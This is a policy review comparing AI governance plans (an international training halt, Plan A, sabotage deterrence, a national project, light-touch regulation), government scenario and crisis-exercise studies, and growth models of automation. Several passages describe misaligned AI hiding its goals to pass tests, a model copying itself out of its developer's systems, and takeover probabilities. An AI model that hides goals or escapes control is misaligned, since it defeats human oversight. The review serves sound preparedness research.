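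The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used. Governments would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site, who would first check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so its developer could not legally train it again. People could keep using existing models but could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to any of them.

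Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, would have to move the chips into a registered and inspected facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at full speed would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a cluster small enough to go unregistered could therefore break the ban only very slowly.

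Limits on compute would not work for long by themselves. Scher and colleagues use the same estimate of algorithmic progress as Genewein and colleagues, a threefold gain each year. After four years at that rate, a training run within the legal limit could produce a model that would take 3⁴ = 81 times as much compute today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

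The draft therefore also restricts research. Governments would control or ban work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on ways to spread training across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would stay legal. Plan A also holds back algorithmic progress, but less strictly. It lets most of the research continue in public, favours larger training runs over algorithmic breakthroughs, and has the consortium decide which algorithms developers may use.

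To enforce the research ban, governments would interview researchers, gather intelligence and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. But they acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers could work on an alternative to current methods, and such a group would be very hard to find. This is probably the weakest part of the draft, because if one such group succeeded, the limits on chips could become irrelevant.

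The draft is more specific than Plan A about who decides. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, must agree unanimously on any new policy. A technical body handles daily business, and its director can change the limits for 30 days in an emergency. The council must also agree unanimously before inspectors can visit a suspected secret site at short notice, so as the draft stands, either country could veto an inspection of itself.

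Both countries would keep their own intelligence operations, and any member with credible evidence of a violation could act on it. Members would normally start with sanctions. If those failed, or if time was short, they could sabotage the AI project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or destroy its data centres, even in a country that had never signed. The treaty would therefore depend on the same threat of force as plans without a treaty.

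The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once alignment researchers had a years-long record of solving problems, experts agreed that their methods worked, and a globally monitored project existed to carry on the work. They leave the exact conditions open, so governments would sign without knowing what would end the halt. The draft is therefore closer to a ban than to a managed transition, although they want superintelligence to remain possible.

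They considered a harsher version in which governments dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give everyone else plenty of time to respond. They decided this probably wasn't worth losing all the chips' safe uses.

### Adopting the treaty in stages

The MIRI team accepts that no government is ready to sign such a treaty. In the 2026 version of their paper, Scher and colleagues point out that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. But signing a statement is much easier than accepting foreign inspectors, so they propose that governments begin with transparency and confidence-building measures and add restrictions as their concern grows,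 which is how arms control has often developed.

The team's own argument counts against stages, because it implies that delay makes the treaty harder to enforce. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research, governments have to control how people use it as well as how developers train its successors. In August 2025 the team did not think existing models were obviously capable enough for this to matter. Genewein and colleagues have since reported that the automation of AI research has begun, so a treaty that mainly limits training now looks less adequate.

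The team acknowledges the halt's drawbacks. People would go without the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and the industry and financial markets would lose money. Inspectors might learn commercial or military secrets. Governments would also gain powers over chips and researchers that they could abuse. The team responds to this last worry by arguing that the current race could leave superintelligence in the hands of perhaps one to ten people. That is a strong answer if superintelligence is near, but if it is decades away, governments would have gained the new powers for much less benefit.

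### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states will restrain one another even without a treaty. A country close to building superintelligence could lose control of the system, which would endanger every other country, or keep control and perhaps be able to dominate them. Its rivals therefore have good reason to disable the project early, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by a physical strike on its data centres. A government that expects this has little to gain from racing. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

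Plan A includes a threat similar to MAIM's, and Davidson doubts that any government would carry it out. That doubt applies less to MAIM, because a state could sabotage a rival's training run with little immediate harm to itself, though it would have to expect retaliation.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)*, a research agenda from the same MIRI team, explains why states would find it difficult to detect, and so to sabotage, each other's AI projects. Security at the leading projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for rival governments to watch the work and interfere with it. Frontier training is fairly visible at present because it needs many thousands of chips, but it would be harder to spot if developers found a way to do the same with far fewer. A rival might also see the data centre but misjudge how close the model inside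 was to being dangerous, and then attack too late or unnecessarily.

The other main objection is the risk of escalation. A government whose data centre has just been attacked may not know whether the attack is over or whether a war has begun. According to *Against racing to AGI (2025)*, the threat works only if the people in charge of AI projects already believe in it. A leader who hadn't understood the threat would press on and be surprised by the attack. Because MAIM has no treaty behind it, there is no agreed way to tell a leader that the project has gone too far.

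Supporters of MAIM can reply that an unrestrained race is also dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that a race raises the risk of escalation too, so it is fairer to compare MAIM with a race than with peace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want states to make the steps of escalation clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would be less likely to start a war. These measures would help, but they require rival governments to talk and to trust some of what they hear, so the better MAIM worked, the more it would resemble an informal treaty.

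MAIM also includes no test for when superintelligence is safe. A state could build it once its rivals had stopped objecting or could no longer interfere. The threat of sabotage might delay superintelligence by several years, but someone would still have to use those years for alignment research or negotiation. In its agenda, the MIRI team therefore asks how states could move from mutual threats to a verified agreement, for instance by promising to share the benefits of AI.

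### A centralised national project

Under this plan, the American government would race to build advanced AI and use its lead to control AI development everywhere else. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* attributes versions of the idea to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei's version predates his 2026 proposals for pacing the whole industry. The government would presumably build superintelligence as soon as it thought it could do so safely, or feared that waiting would be worse.

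A single project would have some advantages. With no domestic competitor to outrun, its leaders could apply the same safeguards throughout and slow down if they had enough of a lead. Protecting one set of model weights would also be easier than protecting several.

But for the plan to work, the project would have to stay ahead, avoid provoking a war, produce an AI that does what its operators want, and turn a technical lead into a decisive one. Then whoever was in charge would have to refrain from using that power to stay in office. The MIRI team, which opposes the plan, rates the danger of misuse by terrorists as low, and the dangers of war, loss of control and permanent authoritarian rule as high. The team admits that it may have misrepresented other people's ideas when it filled in the plan's details.

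Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reach the same conclusion about war for a different reason. They think an American crash programme would typically lead to extreme escalation, because other powers would not wait to see who won. They disagree with the project's supporters mostly about whether China could and would interrupt it.

### Private development under ordinary law

The light-touch course is close to how governments treat AI now. Companies decide what to build and when to release it, while courts and regulators deal with the results. Its supporters can argue that competition and ordinary law adapt better than a treaty, because many courts and agencies can try different rules at once and correct them as harms appear. Treaty negotiators have to decide in advance what will be dangerous, and a single veto can keep a bad rule in force for years.

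The MIRI draft gives this argument some support. It bases its training limits on the algorithms of mid-2025, and it concedes that its definition of AI may be too broad and needs work to exclude things like spellcheckers. Competition also makes it harder for any one company to dominate, and people get the benefits sooner. If AI turns out to be a "normal technology", an unmanaged race is probably the best of the plans.

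However, ordinary law relies on people learning from mistakes, which they must first notice and survive. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview, Kokotajlo argues that a sufficiently capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it no longer needed to. It would pass its tests, and courts would have no case to rule on. A company could fix many visible faults without learning anything about the hidden goals.

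Some supporters of private development would spend heavily on defensive technology, such as protection against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because some weapons are much easier to use than to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might get the new tools first. Hospitals and power companies, for example, could need years to secure systems that an AI could break into immediately.

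The MIRI team also expects that governments won't leave AI to companies once it becomes important to their armed forces. This forecast is plausible and suggests that the light-touch course may not last, but it doesn't show that governments should intervene now.

### Plans B, C, D and S

AI 2040 briefly sketches four alternatives to Plan A. The AI Futures Project considers these the other main ways for the United States to respond. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes them for business readers.

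In Plan B, the president merges the major American AI companies into one project and sabotages China's project. Countries that join the American coalition get access to its AI. The others have no good way to check that the United States is keeping to its own rules, because it refuses to admit foreign inspectors. The two sides escalate from cyberattacks to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president has to choose between handing control to AI systems and moving closer to war.

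In Plan C, the leading company gives up some of its lead to work on safety. China would accept a deal if it could inspect American data centres, but the US government won't allow inspections. The company pauses anyway and resumes when its competitors catch up. Plan D is a race at nearly full speed in which developers spend at least 1% of their resources on safety. Plan S stops frontier progress for at least a few years. One version would halt progress for three to five years and then continue much more slowly than Plan A.

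In a version of Plan C called C+, the government slows development through domestic regulation and tightens controls on chip exports. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. One policy he discusses with 80,000 Hours would require companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers, leaving 20% for research.

The MIRI team thinks that if America paused, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Kokotajlo answers that Chinese developers largely build on American advances, so slower American progress would slow China too. Both could be partly right, since a Chinese company might reach the current frontier within months and then find it much harder to go further without anyone to follow.

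### Where the classifications agree

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* divides the future into four scenarios: a halt, a national project, a light-touch course and a threat of sabotage. Plan S corresponds to the halt, and Plan D to the light-touch course. Plan C is also close to the light-touch course, unless the government adds enough regulation to control the pace. Plan B combines the national project with sabotage meant to help one side win, whereas sabotage under MAIM is meant to keep anyone from winning.

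Plan A doesn't quite match any of the four scenarios. It needs most of what the MIRI team calls an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development on demand, but it lets capability rise after a short pause. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, had earlier ordered five plans by how much institutional support they required. Plan A can be the best option and still be unwise to count on, because it requires so much of that support.

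Both groups prefer a verified international agreement to a national project and think racing is very dangerous. Their shared view is weaker evidence than it looks, because both expect advanced AI to be misaligned unless something changes, and Kokotajlo and Larsen gave feedback on MIRI's draft treaty.

Hamamoto reports that Eli Lifland, another of Plan A's authors, estimates the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 72% under Plan A, 50% under Plan B, 45% under C+, 40% under Plan C and 25% under Plan D. There is no figure for Plan S. Lifland says he is not at all confident in the exact numbers, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. His co-authors might choose other figures. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15%. Lifland's estimate implies a 28% chance of takeover, but the two may not be counting the same outcomes.

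Lifland thinks it would take about 12 months under Plan D to get from AI that automates programming to AI capable of taking over, and about 13 months under Plan C. Yet the estimated chance of avoiding takeover is 15 percentage points higher under Plan C. Most of that gain must come from how the leading company uses its time and compute, because it has hardly any more time than under Plan D.

The estimates are also relevant to which plan to campaign for. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would improve the overall chance of avoiding takeover by 4.7 points. Moving the same amount to Plan C would improve it by 1.5 points. On these figures, someone should work on Plan C rather than Plan A only if they could shift about three times as much probability towards it. An employee at a leading AI company may well be able to do that, but a diplomat is less likely to.

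### The plans compared

| Plan | Political will needed | Verification needed | How it fails | If the danger was overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt (MIRI draft, Plan S) | Very high, for years or decades and in nearly every country | Very high, covering chips, training and research | A secret project succeeds, or a major power leaves | People lose years of benefits and live with unnecessary controls |
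| Verified slowdown (Plan A) | Very high, especially in the United States and China | Very high, covering chips and the work done on them | The deal collapses after the world has built far more compute | Benefits still arrive, but later and with costly inspections |
| Threat of sabotage (MAIM) | Moderate, since each state can act alone | No formal inspections, but excellent intelligence | A state misses a project, or an attack starts a war | States damage useful projects and risk war for little reason |
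| National project (including Plan B) | High in one country, with support from its allies | Little between rivals, but strict internal security | Rivals attack, the AI escapes control, or its owners seize power | One government has provoked an arms race and concentrated power |
| Light touch (Plans C and D) | Low, though C+ needs domestic regulation | Little beyond audits and company reports | Harm comes too quickly for courts or regulators to correct | People get the benefits early and at the lowest cost |

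People who want the same future could still choose different plans because they disagree about facts. If companies can detect and correct misaligned AI as they go, the light-touch course looks much better and a long halt is hard to justify. If AI systems can hide their goals, the case for stopping first is far stronger. The speed of automated AI research matters nearly as much, because courts and legislatures could respond to a change that took ten years but not to one that took ten months. The halt, Plan A and MAIM all depend on dangerous AI continuing to need large, visible stocks of chips. A breakthrough that removed that need would undermine all three and make it harder for a national project to keep its lead. If Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, the United States can slow down alone for a while and negotiate later, but otherwise a pause without China would mostly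 change which country is ahead.

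## What government foresight and crisis exercises found

Under any of these plans, officials would have to notice a dangerous development in AI, work out who is responsible for responding, and act in time. Several public bodies and research institutes have used exploratory scenarios to test how ready governments are to do this.

### Britain's five worlds

GO-Science published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026, working with the government's AI Security Institute and its technology department. The report updates a set of scenarios that GO-Science developed in 2023 with more than 70 experts. The 2023 team gave each of five uncertainties two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations, and discarded the incoherent ones. Experts then voted on the remaining 13 to choose the final five.

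The 2026 version has six uncertainties, because GO-Science now treats job losses separately from adoption. Firms can use AI widely without replacing many people. The other four are capability, access to models, security and cooperation between countries.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Work and growth | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Little growth, with job losses mostly in junior and routine roles | Defences mostly keep up with attacks |
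| Open Frontier | The same as in Slow Burn | Modest growth and considerable job losses | Attacks mostly outpace defences |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | A boom, with people still involved in most tasks | Shared standards prevent most severe misuse |
| Transformation Economy | The same as in Augmented Growth | Rapid productivity growth and widespread job losses, with profits going mostly overseas | Systems are generally safe |
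| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Substantial growth and widespread job losses | Systems with hidden goals control critical services |

Expectations for AI have risen since the first set of scenarios, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which included a future called "AI Disappoints". In Slow Burn, the mildest of the new scenarios, AI still writes nearly all computer code.

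The Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios have the same level of AI capability but turn out very differently. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones, so more businesses and more criminals use AI. A government that capped capability would therefore still have to decide who could use the permitted systems, and for what.

GO-Science warns that slow progress also has risks, because a slowdown would make China more likely to overtake the United States, and a sudden breakthrough afterwards could catch institutions off guard. In the Slow Burn scenario, governments get extra time only because developers run short of chips and good data, and nobody has planned how to use that time.

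Augmented Growth comes closest to a managed transition. Allied countries agree on safety standards but struggle to confirm that everyone follows them. Plan A's inspectors are supposed to solve this problem. Take-Off is the only one of the five scenarios with superintelligence. The United States controls the leading systems, China is close behind, and developers neglect safety in the race between them.

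GO-Science doesn't estimate how likely any of these futures is. It also acknowledges that the scenarios generally assume more capable AI leads to wider adoption, even though law, cost or public distrust could prevent that.

### One training run, two endings

The Centre for Future Generations developed its scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025. It listed 25 factors that could change a major policy or investment decision, then kept the nine that depended least on one another. It dropped job losses, for example, because they mostly follow from how autonomous AI becomes. Outside experts reviewed the work.

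The team also dismissed as unrealistic a scenario in which the United States and China enter an arms race without automated AI research. That seems too confident, since governments could start racing just because they expected AI research to be automated.

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether automated research speeds up progress and whether one actor or several dominate development. In "Big AI", a few companies dominate. In one ending, digital workers drive growth at the expense of human labour, and in the other, the companies become too powerful for governments to challenge.

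"Plateau" is more useful for thinking about preparation. By 2027 progress has slowed, and the leading company bets on one last training run, using five times as much compute as any public model. In the first ending, the results are disappointing and investors pull out, but AI becomes a cheap and ordinary tool, and most people have time to adapt.

In the second ending, the run succeeds. Four months later a rival has a comparable model and releases its weights, with safeguards meant to stop anyone from retraining it for harmful purposes. A research group breaks the safeguards in December 2027, and automated hacking soon overwhelms small firms and local governments. The United States, the EU and China then ban the open release of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but nobody can recall the copies already in circulation.

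Governments have the same information in both stories until the training run finishes, so a European government in early 2027 could not have known which ending it was heading for. It would have needed defences that made sense in either. Better security for small firms and town halls is one example, because cybercrime rises in the first ending too.

Some of the dates now look wrong. The "Plateau" scenario has progress levelling off by late 2026, but Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems were producing hundreds of mathematical manuscripts at that time. Progress could still level off later, and governments would then face the same problem.

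*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) sets out four paths for AI progress as a baseline for the OECD.

### A day in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, about 30 people met in Ottawa for a workshop on AI and national security. They included security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) reports on the workshop.

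The organisers combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers. This gave 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 futures for 2030, from which they chose five:

- In AI Stall, progress nearly stops but people keep finding new uses for existing systems.
- In Precarious Precipice, AI is just short of AGI and mostly controllable.
- In Hypercompetition, two or more companies or states each control a superintelligence.
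- In Hyperpower, only one does.
- In Rogue ASI, a superintelligence escapes human control.

Three of the five scenarios involve superintelligence by 2030. The organisers favoured extreme futures because they think governments neglect them. The workshop's main conclusion was that governments must prepare for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. That may well be right, but the choice of scenarios had already pushed the discussion towards it.

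Participants who discussed the AI Stall scenario thought that adoption alone would transform national security, and that security services might miss the change because of institutional inertia. The Rogue ASI group expected events to move "much faster than decision makers could make decisions". The group considered destroying the world's electronics with electromagnetic pulses but acknowledged that this would cause mass starvation, so it prioritised preventing a rogue ASI from being built.

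In the Hyperpower discussions, participants' views of superintelligence depended on which country controlled it. When the United States had the only one, they debated its benefits and named nuclear war as the main risk. They thought a rival might attack before the gap grew too wide, even if it only believed a superintelligence existed. When China had the only one, nobody identified any benefits, and some called it the worst thing that could happen. Canadian officials would presumably bring the same assumptions to a real crisis, so a record of them is useful.

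Cass-Beggs and da Mota divide possible responses into "no regrets" policies, which would help in most futures, and "necessary bets", which matter mainly in one. The first group includes protection for whistleblowers, a system for reporting AI incidents and stronger defences against cyberattacks. The second includes emergency shutdown mechanisms and an international agreement that could stop the development of superintelligence. Because AI could advance suddenly, they want governments to start on both at once.

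This is difficult because some of the bets conflict. The list for AI Stall includes removing regulations that slow adoption, while the list for Precarious Precipice includes international limits, if these prove necessary, on how much of society anyone may automate. A government can prepare both policies but can't fully carry out both.

The report also mentions a version of Precarious Precipice in which governments agree to hold AI below AGI until researchers can show that going further is safe. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think this would be hard to sustain but could be very prosperous, and less dangerous than a plateau that might end at any moment. This version is the closest their report comes to a managed transition, but they did not make it a separate scenario.

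### What an exercise can show

The Ottawa workshop was a discussion, whereas in a tabletop exercise players act as ministers, officials or company executives and respond to a crisis as the organisers reveal it. Both can expose gaps in preparation, but players find the gaps harder to ignore in a tabletop exercise because someone has to make the next decision.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario that would suit such an exercise, in which an unreleased AI model copies itself out of its developer's systems and onto rented cloud computers. Participants could work out who would notice, which agency would be in charge, whom it would have to consult, and whether it could legally make the cloud company shut the computers down.

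A player who can't answer has found a gap in authority or information. If three agencies plan to call the same few specialists, they have found a gap in staffing. These findings don't depend on how likely the escape is, so exercises are useful even when experts disagree about the future of AI.

Gaps of this kind are common in real crises. Mengesha and colleagues cite research from Chatham House, a British think tank, on the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid-19. In all three, the people and organisations that responded formed their networks during the crisis. The Ottawa participants may have been in a similar position, since several said it was the first time such a varied group had met on the subject.

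An exercise can't show how likely its scenario is, because the organisers choose what happens. It is also a poor guide to what leaders would do with real stakes. A player who orders a data centre shut down doesn't have to face its owners, the voters who relied on it or a rival government that suspects a trick, so players may be bolder or more willing to cooperate than real ministers. A treaty reached in an exercise is therefore weak evidence that real governments would sign one. Exercises are much more reliable when they reveal confusion about who is in charge, because higher stakes would not create the missing legal powers.

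### Planning by capability

Governments often prepare for the dangers they consider most likely. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as Covid-19. The register's method also excludes emerging risks more than two years away and those judged less likely than one in 100,000 years, so it is poorly suited to advanced AI.

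Capability-based planning starts from what a government would need to be able to do across many possible crises. Defence and disaster planners already use it. Mengesha and colleagues, from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and Oxford, adapted it to AI.

The team began by collecting scenarios for four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attack and cyberattack. For each kind, they asked three yes-or-no questions. For cyberattacks, they asked whether anyone intended the harm, whether only a few actors had the capability, and whether the AI acted without human approval. The answers could combine in eight ways, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each combination. This was meant to stop planners from collecting many versions of the same scenario. By comparison, 12 of the 15 scenarios behind an American list of emergency capabilities were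 about terrorism.

Next they identified 65 capabilities a government might need, describing each as an action applied to a target, such as cutting off an AI system already in use.

For each scenario, raters then judge whether each capability would be needed, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also score how much it would help and how much harm it would do to others.

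A shutdown order works best early, when officials may not yet have prepared one. If they manage to put one together later, it may be useless by then. Raters therefore judge whether the government could improvise the measure before delay made it less effective or more harmful.

Finally, the government decides what it values and sorts the ratings accordingly. A cautious government might want capabilities that help in most scenarios without doing severe harm. One worried about extinction might count only capabilities that nothing else could replace in the worst cases.

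### Twelve of thirteen

The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities. The team judged that a government would have to prepare 12 of them in advance because it could not improvise them in time. Some loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 at once, and by the team's definition the response would fail if any required capability was missing.

In the biological and cyber scenarios, the team thought governments could still improvise several of the capabilities, because they could use existing institutions. The team measured the shortfall in preparation at 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks, compared with 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power.

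The exact percentages deserve little weight. The team did the rating itself, and no capability had more than two ratings. A full assessment would mean judging 65 capabilities against 28 scenarios, or 1,820 pairs, with several experts for each. Nobody has much experience of how governments would contain a rogue AI, so the raters were making informed guesses. They also assumed a generic competent government, and a real one might do better or worse. The contrast between the threats is more believable than the percentages, because governments have far more practice with disease and hacking than with AI systems that escape control.

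Two capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, would help with most crises and ranked at or near the top under almost every set of priorities. The exception was a rule that counted only measures able to change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, cutting off deployed AI systems came first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4%.

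Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each type of AI crisis and check which contacts they already have with AI companies and allied regulators. Governments could take both steps now at little cost. Britain could do this work through its National Capabilities Assessment, which covered 23 response capabilities in 2026. But no body is responsible for working out which capabilities AI requires across departments.

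In one scenario, called "Winning the AGI Race", none of the 13 capabilities was indispensable. The team may not have rated the right ones yet. But the result also suggests that an emergency response may be the wrong way to deal with one project winning the race to AGI, because the important decisions, such as who controls the project and who can overrule them, would probably have been made years earlier.

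### Trigger points

The method identifies what a government should be able to do but not when it should start preparing. To decide when to start, planners use trigger points, which are observable events agreed in advance to prompt a change in policy. At the end of the Ottawa workshop, one participant asked which objective measures and milestones governments should watch, and suggested tying a response to each.

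Sarma and colleagues' two conditions for revising plans are triggers of this kind. Outsiders could check whether AI can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, if they had access to the models and good tests. But leading public tests often stop distinguishing between models within two years, and questions leak into training data. Sarma and colleagues therefore want independent evaluators to keep some tests secret and replace them often. They also think yearly reviews would be too slow if AI transformed research in the late 2020s.

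It is harder to observe when AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research, because the evidence is inside the companies. Each company has reasons to keep that evidence private, including competition, its reputation and the prospect of regulation. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the companies agree on common measurements, perhaps with government help. Without such an agreement, a government might not learn that AI was doing most of the research until after the results had appeared.

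Other events are easy to see but come too late to serve as useful triggers. One of the nine factors used by the Centre for Future Generations is whether anyone has published the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations. Nobody could undo such a release, so the trigger would have to come earlier, for instance when a developer finished training the model or announced that it planned to publish the weights.

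Preparation also takes time, so if governments can't improvise most of what they would need, the trigger for building a capability has to come well before the trigger for using it. A model's escape would be an observable trigger, but a government that waited for it before drafting emergency powers over cloud companies would still be unprepared.

Even a well-chosen trigger can cause arguments. Mengesha and colleagues point to climate negotiations, in which disagreement about where a danger threshold lies can prevent countries from acting together. AI companies have published differing thresholds, and outsiders can't reliably confirm that a company has crossed one. Cheap preparations, such as naming a lead agency, can go ahead before these problems are solved. A halt to training would be expensive enough that companies and governments would dispute the measurements, so they would need to agree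 beforehand on who takes them and who settles disputes.

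## Growth models: how quickly partial automation could become full automation

How early governments would have to set their triggers depends on how quickly partial automation becomes full automation. Economists mostly study this with two models. In the weak-link model, the tasks that machines can't do yet limit total output, so growth stays modest until few of those tasks are left. In the research feedback model, AI speeds up the research that improves AI, which may or may not be enough to make progress accelerate. Much of the disagreement about pace comes from people using different models or putting different numbers into the same one.

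### Output limited by the remaining tasks

Economists often call the weak-link idea the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The rest of the shuttle could not make up for the failed seals, however well it worked. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones apply the same reasoning to automation. They treat the economy as a large set of tasks, each done by people or machines, and assume that the tasks are complements, so more of one can't fully make up for less of another.

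A simple version uses the harmonic mean. To calculate it, take the reciprocal of each task's output, average the reciprocals, and take the reciprocal of the result. Suppose there are 100 tasks, each with an output of 1, so total output is also 1. Machines then take over 50 of the tasks and do them in unlimited quantity at no cost. The reciprocal of an unlimited output is zero, so the average is (50 × 0 + 50 × 1)/100 = 0.5, and total output is 1/0.5 = 2. If machines take over a share b of the tasks, output rises by a factor of

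1/(1 − b).

This assumes that the displaced workers do nothing. If they spread out evenly over the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − b) times as many workers and its output rises by the same factor. Total output then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − b)².

| Share of tasks automated | Output if displaced workers stay put | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
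| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

This formula can produce both slow and sudden change. Suppose machines take over one of the original 100 tasks each year, and workers move to the tasks that remain. Output grows by about 2% in the first year, because (100/99)² ≈ 1.02. After 50 years, with half the tasks automated, growth is still only about 4% a year. With ten tasks left it is 23%, and when machines take over the second-to-last task, output quadruples that year. The pace of automation stays constant, but each newly automated task raises output by a larger percentage because fewer weak links remain.

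However, growth need not accelerate. If machines take over 1% of the *remaining* tasks each year, output grows at a steady rate of about 2% a year for as long as this continues. Aghion and his co-authors show that growth can stay constant on such a path even as the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero. This resembles what has happened so far. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification and a roughly 100-million-fold increase in computing power since the early 1970s. It is unclear whether AI will keep removing a roughly constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year or start removing them faster.

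### How much a weak link matters

The harmonic mean is one of many ways to model how tasks combine into total output. Economists measure how easily one task can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like ingredients in a recipe. The harmonic mean corresponds to σ = 1/2. At σ = 1 or above, unlimited output of a single task is enough to make total output unlimited.

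Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a general formula for the case in which nothing else adjusts. If tasks that account for a share s of total costs become free, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy, so making it free and unlimited would raise output by about 2% at σ = 1/2. Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3, which gives less than 1%. They also consider free and unlimited cognitive labour, which they take to be a third of the economy. Output then rises by just under a fifth at σ = 0.3, rises by half at σ = 1/2, and more than triples at σ = 3/4.

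*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist post by the managing editor of the journal that published a related article by Jones, gives a gain of 19% for replacing half of all economic inputs. But with σ = 0.3, the formula gives 19% for a third of inputs and about 35% for half. Small gains of this kind depend heavily on assumptions that summaries can easily omit.

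The formula also assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining paid work and were as productive as the people already there, they would double the labour in those jobs, whose wages make up another third of the economy. With the same stock of capital, output would rise by about 48% at σ = 0.3. The real figure would probably be lower, because many office workers would be less productive in jobs such as electrical work. But the formula's gain of just under a fifth is close to a minimum if AI can do all cognitive work at no cost.

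### Two very different futures from one model

Jones and Tonetti turn these one-off gains into a path over time by estimating how quickly machines and people have improved at their tasks. They find that a firm gains nothing when it first switches a task from a worker to a machine, because it switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving and the worker would not have. They estimate that if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth.

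Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. In the first, machines across the whole economy improve at the rate they have in American business since 1950, 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% above its old trend. They had put that gain at 19% in an earlier draft. In the second, machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and is close to 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people, though that date only marks where the model stops being usable.

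The computer-industry version starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the historical average, so it is more of an upper limit than a description of the present. Jones and Tonetti regard the two versions as extremes and expect reality to fall between them.

The slow version is uncertain because long-run growth in this model is sensitive to Φ, a measure of how strongly new ideas lead to more ideas once machines help to produce them. Growth eventually settles at Φn/(1 − Φ), where n is population growth, unless Φ is 1 or more, in which case it never settles. For American business, the calculated value of Φ is 0.95. With population growth of 1% a year, growth would eventually reach 0.95 × 1%/0.05 = 19% a year, though this would take well over a century. At Φ = 0.90, the long-run rate would be 9%.

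The historical data are not nearly precise enough to distinguish 0.95 from 1. Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by having ChatGPT list the tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each had been automated in different years, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

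Their simulations are more useful for assessing warning signs. In the slow version, they compare a future in which machines eventually do every task, one in which people always keep 3% of tasks, and one in between. The three growth paths are indistinguishable for 75 years, so a government relying on growth statistics would not know whether full automation was coming until very late.

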